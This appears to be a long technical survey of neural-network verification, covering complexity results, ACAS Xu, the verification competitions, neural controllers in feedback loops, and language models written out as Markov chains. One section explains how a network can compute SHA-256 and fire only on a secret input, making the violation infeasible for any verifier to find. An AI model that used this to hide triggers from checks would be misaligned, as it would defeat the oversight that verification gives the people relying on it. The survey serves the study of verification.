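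The proof starts from statements that combine "for every" and "there exists". Deciding whether such a statement is true is PSPACE-complete. Take the statement "for every bit a there exists a bit b that differs from a". The network's input is a two-bit number that gives a choice of b for each case, a = 0 and a = 1. The network outputs this number unchanged, along with the constant 01, which lists the value of a in each case. The specification requires the two outputs to differ in every bit. The input 10 achieves this, so the statement is true.

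With k "for every" variables there are 2^k cases, and each number needs 2^k bits. For k = 40, a single number would fill about 137 gigabytes. But specifying that width takes only 41 binary digits, so the problem still counts as small. Classes like PSPACE measure difficulty relative to the length of the problem's description, so the problem looks so hard because its description is short.

No one runs networks on numbers of that size. Alsmann and colleagues suggest that for a network already on its hardware, it is more realistic to count every bit of the width, as with actual processor registers. Henzinger and colleagues had conceded that their specifications can express more than engineers usually need. For ordinary linear specifications, verifying a quantised network is NP-complete, as it is for a network that uses real numbers.

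The last entry in the table remains open. Fixed-point addition works from right to left with a carry, as on paper, so a checker can process enormous numbers one digit at a time while storing very little. Floating-point addition must first line the numbers up. To add 1.5 × 10^9 and 2.5 × 10^2, it shifts one of them by seven places, and the checker has to store the digits in between. Polynomial memory is enough if the length of the exponent is fixed, because that limits the shift, but otherwise the shift can be exponentially long.

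The best known upper limit for that case is NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Nobody knows whether the problem is that hard or whether a better method would show that it is in PSPACE.

### A violation that nobody can find

The 3-SAT construction shows that hard networks exist if P and NP differ, but it doesn't identify a particular one. Cryptography supplies a concrete candidate. The standard hash function SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 256 bits. Its rules are public, and a laptop can apply them almost instantly. Its designers intended that nobody could work backwards from a string to a file that produces it.

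Chips calculate SHA-256 with logic gates, and ReLUs can reproduce every gate. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1), and "exactly one of x and y" is x + y − 2 × max(0, x + y − 1). An engineer could build the whole function for 256-bit inputs this way with roughly a hundred thousand ReLUs, a small number for a modern network.

Suppose the engineer also picks a secret input and uses its hash as a target. A final unit compares each new hash with the target. If M of the 256 bits match, the unit outputs max(0, M − 255), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 otherwise.

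The specification "the output is always 0" is false, and the engineer has an input that proves it. There are finitely many inputs (2^256), so an exhaustive search would find a violation. But a million processors each testing a billion inputs per second would need about 4 × 10^54 years to try them all, and no feasible shortcut is publicly known.

Access to the weights does not help. In the earlier example of a network that misbehaves on a secret 16-byte code, someone inspecting the weights might have found the code. This network contains only the hash of the secret, and SHA-256 was designed to make recovering a secret from its hash infeasible.

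If a complete verifier were fast on networks like this one, an attacker could use it to break the hash function. The attacker would fix the first bit of the input at 0 and check whether the output can still be 1. If so, the attacker would keep the 0, and otherwise change it to 1. Repeating this for each bit would reveal a matching input after at most 256 checks.

A true specification can be just as hard to verify. Suppose the engineer chooses the target at random instead of calculating it from a secret. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, there is about a 37% chance that no 256-bit input produces this target. In that case the network would be safe, but nobody would have a feasible way to prove it.

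All this assumes that SHA-256 is hard to reverse, which nobody has proved. Cryptographers trust it because many skilled people have tried to reverse it and failed. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not settle the matter, because the hard cases might still be rare, and a hash function has to be hard to reverse for almost every target.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-hardness means that no algorithm can solve every reachability problem in polynomial time unless P equals NP. But a single network with a single specification is one fixed case, like chess on the standard board, and NP-hardness implies nothing about how hard that case is. A fast program for it exists, because either the program that prints "safe" or the one that prints "unsafe" is correct, even if we don't know which.

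Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, and an answer might change little for verification in practice. Even if P equals NP, the polynomial-time algorithm might take n^100 steps. If they differ, some networks are hard to verify, but the trained network an engineer needs to check might not be one of them.

There is reason to hope that trained networks are easier to verify. Hard cases might depend on weights that fit together too exactly to arise from training, so that the slightest change to the weights would make them easy. The simplex method, a popular algorithm for linear programs, behaves similarly. It can take exponential time on carefully designed problems, but adding a little random noise to any of them makes it fast on average.

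*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this hope by adding random noise to every weight and constant in a network. The noise has a typical size of about 0.0005, while most of the weights and constants are between ⅓ and 1 in size. The paper proves that no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average for every network disturbed in this way unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP, which few specialists expect.

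The proof relies on an earlier result that it is NP-hard even to tell 3-SAT puzzles with a solution from those in which every attempt breaks at least 10% of the clauses. Soltanalian translates a puzzle with m clauses into a one-layer network whose highest possible output is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any attempt breaks. With 600 clauses, the maximum is 200 if the puzzle has a solution and at most 180 if every attempt breaks at least 10% of the clauses. The specification sets the limit halfway between, at 190. Even if the noise in all the weights pushes the output in the same direction, it shifts the output by less than 6 on average, too little to cross the limit.

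So these networks can remain hard to verify after a small disturbance. But they are still logic puzzles translated into networks, and Soltanalian says the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Experiments suggest that the difficulty of verification depends heavily on how many ReLUs a verifier has to guess about. Henzinger and colleagues tested a quantised network with 52,650 parameters that reads handwritten digits. They ran 391 checks of whether small changes to an image could change the network's answer. Before each search, their program calculated the range of values each unit could receive and simplified any unit whose behaviour that range already determined. The program completed 318 checks with all its improvements, but only 88 without this simplification.

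This step does not change the problem's complexity class. It changed the number of cases left to search, which depends on the particular network and on how large a range of inputs the specification covers. An engineer can influence both. Unless P equals NP, no sound and complete verifier can be guaranteed to be fast on every ReLU network.

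## ACAS Xu and the verification competitions: what gets proved about real networks

Worst-case results don't show how hard it is to verify the networks that engineers actually train. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes close. Its developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. That was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

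*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time left until the aircraft are no longer separated in height (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (weights and constants).

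A computer could read every entry of the old table in seconds. But each network takes five 32-bit inputs, which have 2^160 possible combinations, or about 1.5 × 10^48. A million processors each testing a billion combinations per second would need about 5 × 10^25 years. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, far too few to rule out a rare mistake.

### Ten properties, from days to seconds

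Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, each covering a whole region of inputs. Property 3, for example, concerns an approaching aircraft that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. In this region, "clear of conflict" must never get the best score.

The verifier Reluplex avoids checking every combination of active and inactive states for the 300 ReLUs. It extends the simplex method for linear programs by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input, then repairing the mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, active and inactive, only after repairing the same ReLU five times. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest often had only one possible state.

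Some properties apply to only some of the networks, which left 171 property-network pairs to check. Reluplex proved the property for 130 of them, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The 166 answers took about ten days of computing.

Nearly all the violations concerned property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because a network's advice for that input was inconsistent with the lookup table.

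Current tools are much faster. The table compares Reluplex with PyRAT, a French verifier, using times that Ladner and colleagues report from the 2026 neural network verification competition.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower aircraft: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks in 4.6 days, no answer for 4 | Proved for all 45 in about 73 seconds |
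| 6. Distant aircraft: "clear of conflict" | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 10 seconds |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer | Violated, 1.8 seconds |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated, 11 hours | Violated, 1.4 seconds |
| 9. Nearby aircraft after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved in 28 hours | Proved in 2.1 seconds |

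The 2026 times exclude PyRAT's startup time of about 7.5 seconds, and part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, including a graphics processor. Three tools in the competition solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found 47 violations.

None of the ten properties guarantees that two aircraft will miss each other, since that depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move.

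### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The best tools now calculate limits on what each unit can output, layer by layer, and divide the problem into cases where those limits are too loose. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how this works:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

output = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the specification requires the output to be at most 0.6.

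The simplest kind of bound propagation carries intervals through the network. The sum inside h₁ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The sum inside h₂ lies between −3 and 1, so h₂ also lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is too high to prove the specification. The bound is loose because it combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, which can't happen because when h₁ is 1, x is 1 and so is h₂.

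Straight lines do better than intervals because they keep track of x. On this range, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2, the line that joins its two end points. And h₂ is never below ¼(2x − 1), because a quarter of a positive number is less than the number and a quarter of a negative number is less than zero. Together these give

output ≤ (x + 1)/2 − ¼(2x − 1) = ¾.

Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, but ¼ gives the lowest limit here. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, adjusts such slopes automatically, and the α in its name refers to this adjustment.

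The limit of 0.75 is still above 0.6, so the verifier branches on whether h₁ is active. If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and h₁ is 0, so the output can't be positive. If it is active, x lies between 0 and 1 and h₁ equals x. With a slope of ½ for h₂, the output is then at most x − ½(2x − 1) = ½. The output is below 0.6 in both cases, which proves the specification.

If a case remains unproved, the verifier splits it again on another ReLU. In the worst case it has to split on nearly all of them, so the method still takes exponential time. In practice, most of the effort goes into making the bounds tight enough to avoid splits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to α,β-CROWN that discards any part of a case already known to be safe. This more than halved the running time on one set of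 control problems.

For networks with few inputs, verifiers can also split the input ranges. Halving all five ranges of an ACAS Xu network gives 32 smaller regions, whereas doing the same for a network that takes a small colour photograph, with 3,072 inputs, would give 2^3,072. This partly explains why ACAS Xu networks have become easy to verify while image networks of modest size have not.

Here too, x can be any real number in its range, and the proof would be no shorter if x could take only 2^32 values. Katz and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that replaced a region with a finite set of points and checked those. The earlier method's proofs hold only if the points represent the region correctly, whereas a proof over the real numbers also covers everything between the points. But computers round their results, so the running network can differ slightly from the one in the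 proof.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving that the specification held in 1,982 and finding violations in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. The AI system Claude Code wrote Vibecheck's code over two months under the direction of two researchers.

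A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, shows roughly how much branching contributes. It searches for a violation and then calculates bounds once, without branching. It found 1,007 violations, not far behind the winner, but completed only 544 proofs.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
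| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

Size is not the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, because transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than a simple stack of ReLU layers.

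Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. This may be a real advance, but the competition could not confirm it, because the designers of these problems had removed nearly every image with a known violation. A verifier that wrongly declared every problem proved might also have received full marks. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

Verification can time out even on networks trained to be verifiable. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that rewards tight bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. The verifier failed to finish within 1,000 seconds in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%. For one design, widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%.

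This kind of training also lowers accuracy. When Kaulen trained a network to resist small changes to an image, it labelled 84% of the test images correctly, and the verifier proved 66% both correct and robust. A network of the same design, trained to resist changes four times as large, labelled only 57% correctly, and the verifier proved 35% both correct and robust.

The winner's 94% is not an estimate for networks in general. The sentence classifiers account for almost a third of the problems, and without them the figure is 91%. The participants also vote on which sets of problems enter the main track, and the designers adapt networks to what the tools can handle. They reduced the number of layers and attention heads in the vision transformers and replaced one standard component with another. In an object detector, they replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. However,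 the designers of several sets made their sets harder by removing images that a basic method could already verify.

### Verifiers make mistakes

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate gave 955 of these, after a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. The winner gave one, nnenum gave 58, and fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94.

A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check it. They have no comparable test for a claimed proof, and reject it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if counterexamples are hard to find.

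Two sets of problems are meant to expose such errors. One contains deliberately hidden violations, and α,β-CROWN made its mistake on that set. The other is Manino's set of 100 logic puzzles written as networks. Four tools solved all 100, so puzzles with up to 100 variables are now manageable even though the general problem is NP-hard. SuperSimple got 14 wrong.

As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to supply proofs of their own, like the certificates that hardware model checkers produce.

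### What a robustness proof covers

Most of the competition's problems concern local robustness or something close to it. A network is locally robust at an input if every input within a chosen distance gets the same label. Researchers can specify this property without defining mathematically what a cat looks like. A person labels one photograph, and the property requires only that almost identical images get that label.

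Each photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values from 0 to 255. If each value may change by up to 2, it has five options, so the neighbourhood of one photograph contains about 5^3,072, or 10^2,147, images. Enumerating them all is impossible, but bound propagation can cover them in seconds.

But there are about 10^7398 possible images of this size, and proofs for all 10,000 test photographs would cover roughly one in 10^5247 of them. That fraction exaggerates the problem, because most of the rest are meaningless noise. It matters more in practice that a second photograph of the same cat, taken a moment later, would almost certainly fall outside the neighbourhood. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movement, but over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

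Verification time rises quickly as the neighbourhood grows. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network around five inputs. At one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness within a distance of 0.01, 22 minutes within 0.05 and four hours within 0.1. At another, the network was robust within 0.025 but not within 0.05.

They also defined a global version, in which any two sufficiently similar inputs, anywhere in the input domain, must produce similar outputs. Checking it requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search must cover a much larger region. They could check this property only for small networks.

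### The distance to a language model

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. That is nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Developers rarely publish the size of their newest models, but many are probably larger than GPT-3.

The sentence classifiers come closest to language in the main track. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A network with 4,000 parameters then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers. The verifier checks whether every point in the box gets the right label, and it found violations in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. When it proves that a box has no violations, the proof covers only the small classifier.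 A new rewording is covered only if the language model places it inside the box.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to a complete language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It checks whether the model's top-ranked next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change very slightly. The method relies on an approximation with a safety factor. In tests on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, the researchers found no wrong certificates with a factor of 2, but found some with a factor of 1.5. They searched for errors using random samples and deliberate attacks, so finding none is weaker evidence than a proof. The larger factor also reduced the share of certified cases from 54% to 40% for changes of up to 0.002.

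Replacing one word with another usually changes these numbers by much more than 0.002, so such a neighbourhood probably contains no other text. Certifying it therefore gives little evidence of how the model responds to a different prompt.

The ACAS Xu properties are broader, because they cover every encounter of a certain kind. They can be written down because five physical quantities describe an encounter, and a few inequalities can separate the dangerous encounters from the rest. Nobody knows how to write inequalities that pick out every request that might lead a language model to produce a working computer virus.

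## Neural controllers in a loop: guarantees for k steps and for all steps

A controller's output changes the situation it faces next, so a property of every single output may not settle how the whole system behaves. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor whose walls are 5 metres either side of the centre line, and x is its distance to the right of that line. At each step, a network with two ReLUs computes a sideways correction

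u = 2.5 × max(0, −x) − 2.5 × max(0, x),

and the robot moves to x + u. A verifier can easily prove that this network always steers towards the centre. But the corrections are too large. A robot that starts 1 metre to the right moves to −1.5, then 2.25, −3.375 and 5.06, so it hits a wall on the fourth step.

### Unrolling the loop

Engineers check such systems by unrolling them, which means making k copies of the network and adding conditions that link each copy's input to the previous copy's input and output. For the robot, the condition is that each new position equals the old one plus the correction. A verifier can then treat the whole chain as one large network and search for a starting position between −1 and 1 that leads into a wall. It finds none with three copies, because the robot gets at most 3.375 metres from the centre in three steps, but it finds the crash with four. This is bounded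 model checking, a method also used on circuits, applied to a transition rule that contains a neural network.

Someone has to write the linking conditions, which model the environment. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, did this for three controllers that manage computer networks and data centres. Where they could not describe the environment exactly, they wrote conditions that allow every step it can take and some that it cannot. Their proofs therefore hold for the real environment too, but a reported violation may involve a step that could never happen.

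Unrolling makes verification much harder. If one copy of the network has n ReLUs, k copies have kn, and the number of possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs grows from 2^n to 2^(kn). For a controller with 48 ReLUs, that is about 3 × 10^14 combinations for one decision and 3 × 10^144 for ten. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and gives advice every second, so the unrolled network for a one-minute encounter would have 18,000 ReLUs.

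### Three controllers for computer networks

Eliyahu and colleagues chose three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Aurora decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet, Pensieve picks the resolution for each four-second chunk of a video, and DeepRM decides when to start jobs on a shared group of computers. The networks are small, with 48, 384 and 20 units respectively. Their inputs are a few meaningful measurements, such as delays and download times, so it is possible to write down properties that matter to users.

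Some of the properties require something to happen eventually. A violation of such a property is a cycle of states in which it never happens, because the system could repeat that cycle forever. Pensieve's input includes a countdown of the remaining chunks, so its states never repeat. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore looked for k bad decisions in a row instead.

| Controller | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
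| Aurora | In excellent conditions, the sending rate eventually changes | No violation up to k = 10 |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, the rate eventually rises | Violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | After heavy data loss, the rate falls at once | Violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | If heavy loss continues, the rate eventually falls | No violation up to k = 8, no answer for 9 or 10 |
| Pensieve | On a fast connection, it eventually leaves the lowest resolution | Violated at every k from 2 to 8 |
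| Pensieve | On a slow connection, it eventually picks the lowest resolution | No violation up to k = 8 |
| DeepRM | Four rules about when to start a job and when to wait | Three violated at k = 1 |

Aurora should eventually raise its rate on a perfect connection, but in the violation at k = 2 it keeps lowering the rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. In Pensieve's longest violation, a 36-second video plays at the lowest resolution after the first chunk, although the connection could have carried a higher one.

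Running time grows quickly with the number of steps, k. For the property about continued heavy loss, the search took seconds up to k = 3, minutes for k = 4 to 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9 it was still running after 24 hours.

Eliyahu and colleagues warn against treating the violations as faults in the original products. They had to replace Aurora's smooth units with ReLUs and retrain it, and they removed the randomness from the other two controllers' choices. Some of these systems also have hand-written rules that override the network.

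### Proofs that cover every step

A search to depth 8 does not cover step 9. To close this gap, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied k-induction, the method that proves a circuit property by examining k steps from an arbitrary state. They asked whether Aurora could see heavy loss in five states in a row without the network lowering its rate. After about 4.5 hours, the verifier showed that no such sequence exists. Because the search could start from any state, including ones Aurora might never reach, the result covers every five consecutive decisions in a run of any length. The proof also needed fewer copies of the network than the bounded search that had timed out.

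The proof that Aurora slows down when the network is congested applies only when all ten of the most recent measurements show at least twice as much data sent as received, and delays within 1% of their minimum. Links that have almost no room to store waiting packets can lose data with so little delay.

Amir and colleagues also report a proof, with k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. Eliyahu and colleagues had found a violation of that property, also with k = 2. The two results cannot both be right if they concern the same network and the same formal property. The two papers agree on heavy loss, so the proof for that case is safer to rely on.

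A single step was enough to prove that Pensieve never picks the highest resolution on a slow connection. The proof assumes that all eight recent chunks took the same time to download, and that this time is between 4 and 15 seconds. It covers only times in steps of a tenth of a second, so it does not apply to a download time of 4.15 seconds.

DeepRM's violations had a common cause. Amir and colleagues proved that whenever the queue is full of identical jobs, the network ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the computers are. Because this property holds for every such input, it holds at every step where one occurs, so the proof did not require unrolling.

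*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea, but its two copies of a controller represent two slightly different situations at the same moment instead of two successive steps. One property it analyzes is that a faster connection should never make Pensieve choose a much lower resolution. If this holds for every input in the range, it holds at every step of every run that stays within the range.

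Even so, while the verifiers settled most questions about Pensieve when each input could vary over 60% or 80% of its normal range, they hit the ten-minute limit on many more at 100%. A version of Pensieve with 27,000 parameters performed about as well as one with 103,000, and the verifiers left about 45% fewer questions about it unanswered.

The violations could be severe. CMARS, a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users, gave one group 3 of 30 units when the radio network was quiet. Changing the inputs by at most a thousandth of their range raised this to 29. Proving that no such jump can occur would still not show where the system ends up after many steps. The corridor robot, for example, crashes even though its network satisfies a sensible property on every input.

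### Depths and sizes in 2026

For controllers that steer physical objects, the environment model consists of equations of motion. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett tested a new verifier, CLIPPER, on twelve tasks from a 2025 competition for such systems (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). The tasks have 2 to 12 state variables, such as positions and speeds, and run for 10 to 50 steps. The table shows six of the tasks.

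| Task | State variables | Steps | Units in the controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 seconds |
| Turning a rigid body to a set orientation | 6 | 30 | 192 | 3.5 seconds |
| Driving a simple car to a target | 4 | 50 | 500 | 79 seconds |
| Steering a robot around an obstacle | 4 | 30 | 128 | 14 minutes |
| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | 40 | 512 | Not solved |
| Stabilising a quadrotor drone | 12 | 50 | 192 | Not solved |

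The specification is false in four of the twelve tasks, and CLIPPER proved it in six of the other eight. An earlier verifier that encodes the whole loop as one optimisation problem took more than an hour for the simple car.

The fifty steps are hard to compare with the eight or ten of 2021 because the tasks are very different. The simple car's controller has 25,000 units when unrolled, which in principle allows 2^25,000 lists, but CLIPPER's first pass found only 7 units that could be either active or inactive. The car starts within a square with sides of 0.05, and its heading and speed are fixed almost exactly, so nearly every unit has only one possible state. CLIPPER never had to split on a unit in any of the twelve tasks, because most of the uncertainty came from approximating the equations of motion. Aurora's proofs, in contrast, had to allow for any starting state.

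The bounds also get looser with every step. CLIPPER encloses the possible states after each step in a box, and boxes fit badly when the states rotate. If a square of possible states turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. Twenty such steps would make the box about 1,000 times its original width, even if the true set of states had not grown. CLIPPER limits this by dividing the states into smaller boxes, which takes time. *Vancomycert* (2026), a paper on an automated system for giving an antibiotic, describes the build-up of approximation errors as a basic limit on this kind of verifier.

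The cruise control proof covers five seconds, during which the car in front brakes and the controller is meant to keep a safe distance. According to the task's equations, the front car has slowed from 32 to about 23 metres per second by the end of those five seconds and is still braking.

### ACAS Xu in closed loop

The ACAS Xu properties that verifiers now prove in seconds each concern a single piece of advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether following the advice prevents collisions. To make the problem manageable, they modified the system so that, before each decision, it rounds the relative position of the two aircraft to a 500-foot grid, their speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and the heading to steps of 1.5 degrees. The network can therefore receive only finitely many different inputs.

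They then searched backwards from collisions, which they defined as the aircraft being at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They divided these situations along the grid lines into 1,267,200 starting points, one for each combination of four position squares, 11 ranges for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the other aircraft's speed, 240 for the heading, five possible previous commands and two cases for vertical movement.

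From each one, the program calculates where the aircraft could have been a second earlier if the system had given a particular command, such as "weak left". It lists the grid cells that this region touches and runs the network on each. It drops any cell where the network would have given a different command, because the collision can't have come from there. It repeats this for the remaining cells, going back one more second each time. If no cells remain, that collision is impossible. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

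The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding, the original networks also let the aircraft collide. In one case, a slow aircraft started turning as soon as a fast one came into range, but too late to avoid it. In another, one aircraft was leaving the other's path when the system turned it back. A third collision, at the end of a 159-second encounter, followed a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The switch came just as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range.

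Random simulation could have missed many of these. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. In 150 million encounters, Bak and Tran saw no collisions with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

They also proved that, for part of the range, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system never allows a collision in their model. The proof required a finer grid, 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes on a large server.

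### Why a finite grid helped here

Using a coarse, finite grid made the analysis possible. The grid has only about 1.5 billion cells within the system's range, and the backward search visits only those that might lead to a collision. The networks were already finite because their inputs were 32-bit numbers, but that didn't help because there were about 10^48 possible inputs.

The grid is this small because only five numbers describe an encounter: two for relative position, one for heading and two for speed. Halving the spacing for all five would multiply the number of cells by 32. The quadrotor task has 12 state variables, and a grid with 100 values for each would have 10^24 cells. A computer checking a billion cells per second would need about 32 million years.

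The search also depends on knowing how aircraft move. For a given command, Bak and Tran's equations determine the motion over the next second, and the program can run them backwards exactly. Nobody has such equations for internet traffic. The networks, however, could be of any size or design, because the method only runs them, without analysing their weights.

The safety proof covers only the rounded system, not the original networks. A manufacturer could make the proof apply to an aircraft by building the rounding into its software. Bak and Tran note that the resulting system would behave like a large lookup table, which the networks were meant to replace.

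They also prove that repeatedly refining the grid must eventually either show that a rounded version of the system is safe or find a collision in the original. For the most awkward cases, they argue that the refinement has to stop because 32-bit numbers have limited precision. They acknowledge that dividing the whole space that finely would be very impractical.

### What a k-step certificate covers

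A certificate of "no violation within k steps" covers only those k steps in the modelled environment. One way to cover all later steps is to find an invariant, a condition that every step preserves. Suppose the corridor robot's designers reduce the 2.5 in its network to 1.5. Each step then takes the robot from x to −0.5x, so a robot within 1 metre of the centre stays within 1 metre. The proof requires one copy of the network and holds for any number of steps.

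A proof for k steps also covers all steps if someone can show that k is a completeness threshold, meaning that k steps are enough to reveal any violation. Similarly, Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft covers encounters of any length because its backward search continued until there were no cells left to explore.

The third possibility is to make sure the system never runs for more than k steps. A proof about nine chunks of video is complete if the video has only nine chunks. Otherwise, a timer outside the network could stop the system, but the timer has to be reliable and stopping has to be safe. Switching off cruise control after five seconds, for example, would be unsafe if the car ahead were braking.

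All of these arguments depend on the environment model. *BernBRS* (2026) merges a controller and its environment model into one network with no approximation error, but its guarantee still covers only the loop that the user supplies. If the improved corridor robot moves twice as far as each command specifies, perhaps because someone fitted larger wheels, each step takes it from x to −2x. Starting at 1 metre, it hits a wall on the third step, even though the proof about the model is correct.

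Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every command instantly and another aircraft that flies straight. A collision under such favourable conditions is strong evidence against the system, but a proof of safety is only weak evidence for it. Bak and Tran also check for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran suggest closing this gap by enlarging the sets of states they check.

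Designers can make a proof more robust by including a range of behaviour in the model. The improved robot's invariant still holds if the robot moves anywhere from zero to 1⅓ times the commanded distance at each step. Someone then has to measure the real robot to confirm that it stays within that range.

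## A language model written out as a finite machine

A language model also runs in a loop, in which software adds each new token to the context and the longer context becomes the next input. This loop is easier to describe than a robot's or an aircraft's because, while the model writes without interruption, its next input depends only on the current context and the token the software picks.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model exactly as a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present state and chance. For a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context of at most K tokens, each possible context is a state. From each state the chain can move to T states, one for each token the model might add, with the probabilities the model gives those tokens. Once the context is full, each new token pushes out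 the oldest one. The chain has T + T² + … + T^K states. When T is large, the last term makes up nearly all of that sum, so there are about T^K states.

### A model with 14 states

Zekri and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model small enough to write out in full. Its vocabulary has two tokens, 0 and 1, and its context window holds three tokens.

| Length of context | States | Next step |
|---|---|---|
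| 1 | 0, 1 | Add a token |
| 2 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | Add a token |
| 3 | 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 | Drop the first token and add a new one |

In one example, a small network was trained on a sequence of 40 digits, in which each digit is 0 if the three before it add up to an even number and 1 if they add up to an odd number. After 011 the sum is 2, so the next digit should be 0 and the three-digit context should become 110. The trained network also gives the wrong digit some probability, so the context can become 111 instead.

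They then ran the network on all 14 contexts and recorded the probabilities in a table with 14 rows and 14 columns. Each row has two entries above zero, for a total of 28 out of 196. With this table, a program can answer any question about what the model writes. For example, it can calculate how likely a prompt is to lead to 111 within ten steps, or find the prompt most likely to do so.

### From 14 states to 10^695,125

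Zekri and colleagues calculate that the same table for GPT-3 would have about 10^9632 nonzero entries. GPT-3's training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens. Even if each token had supplied a different entry, training would have covered less than one entry in 10^9620.

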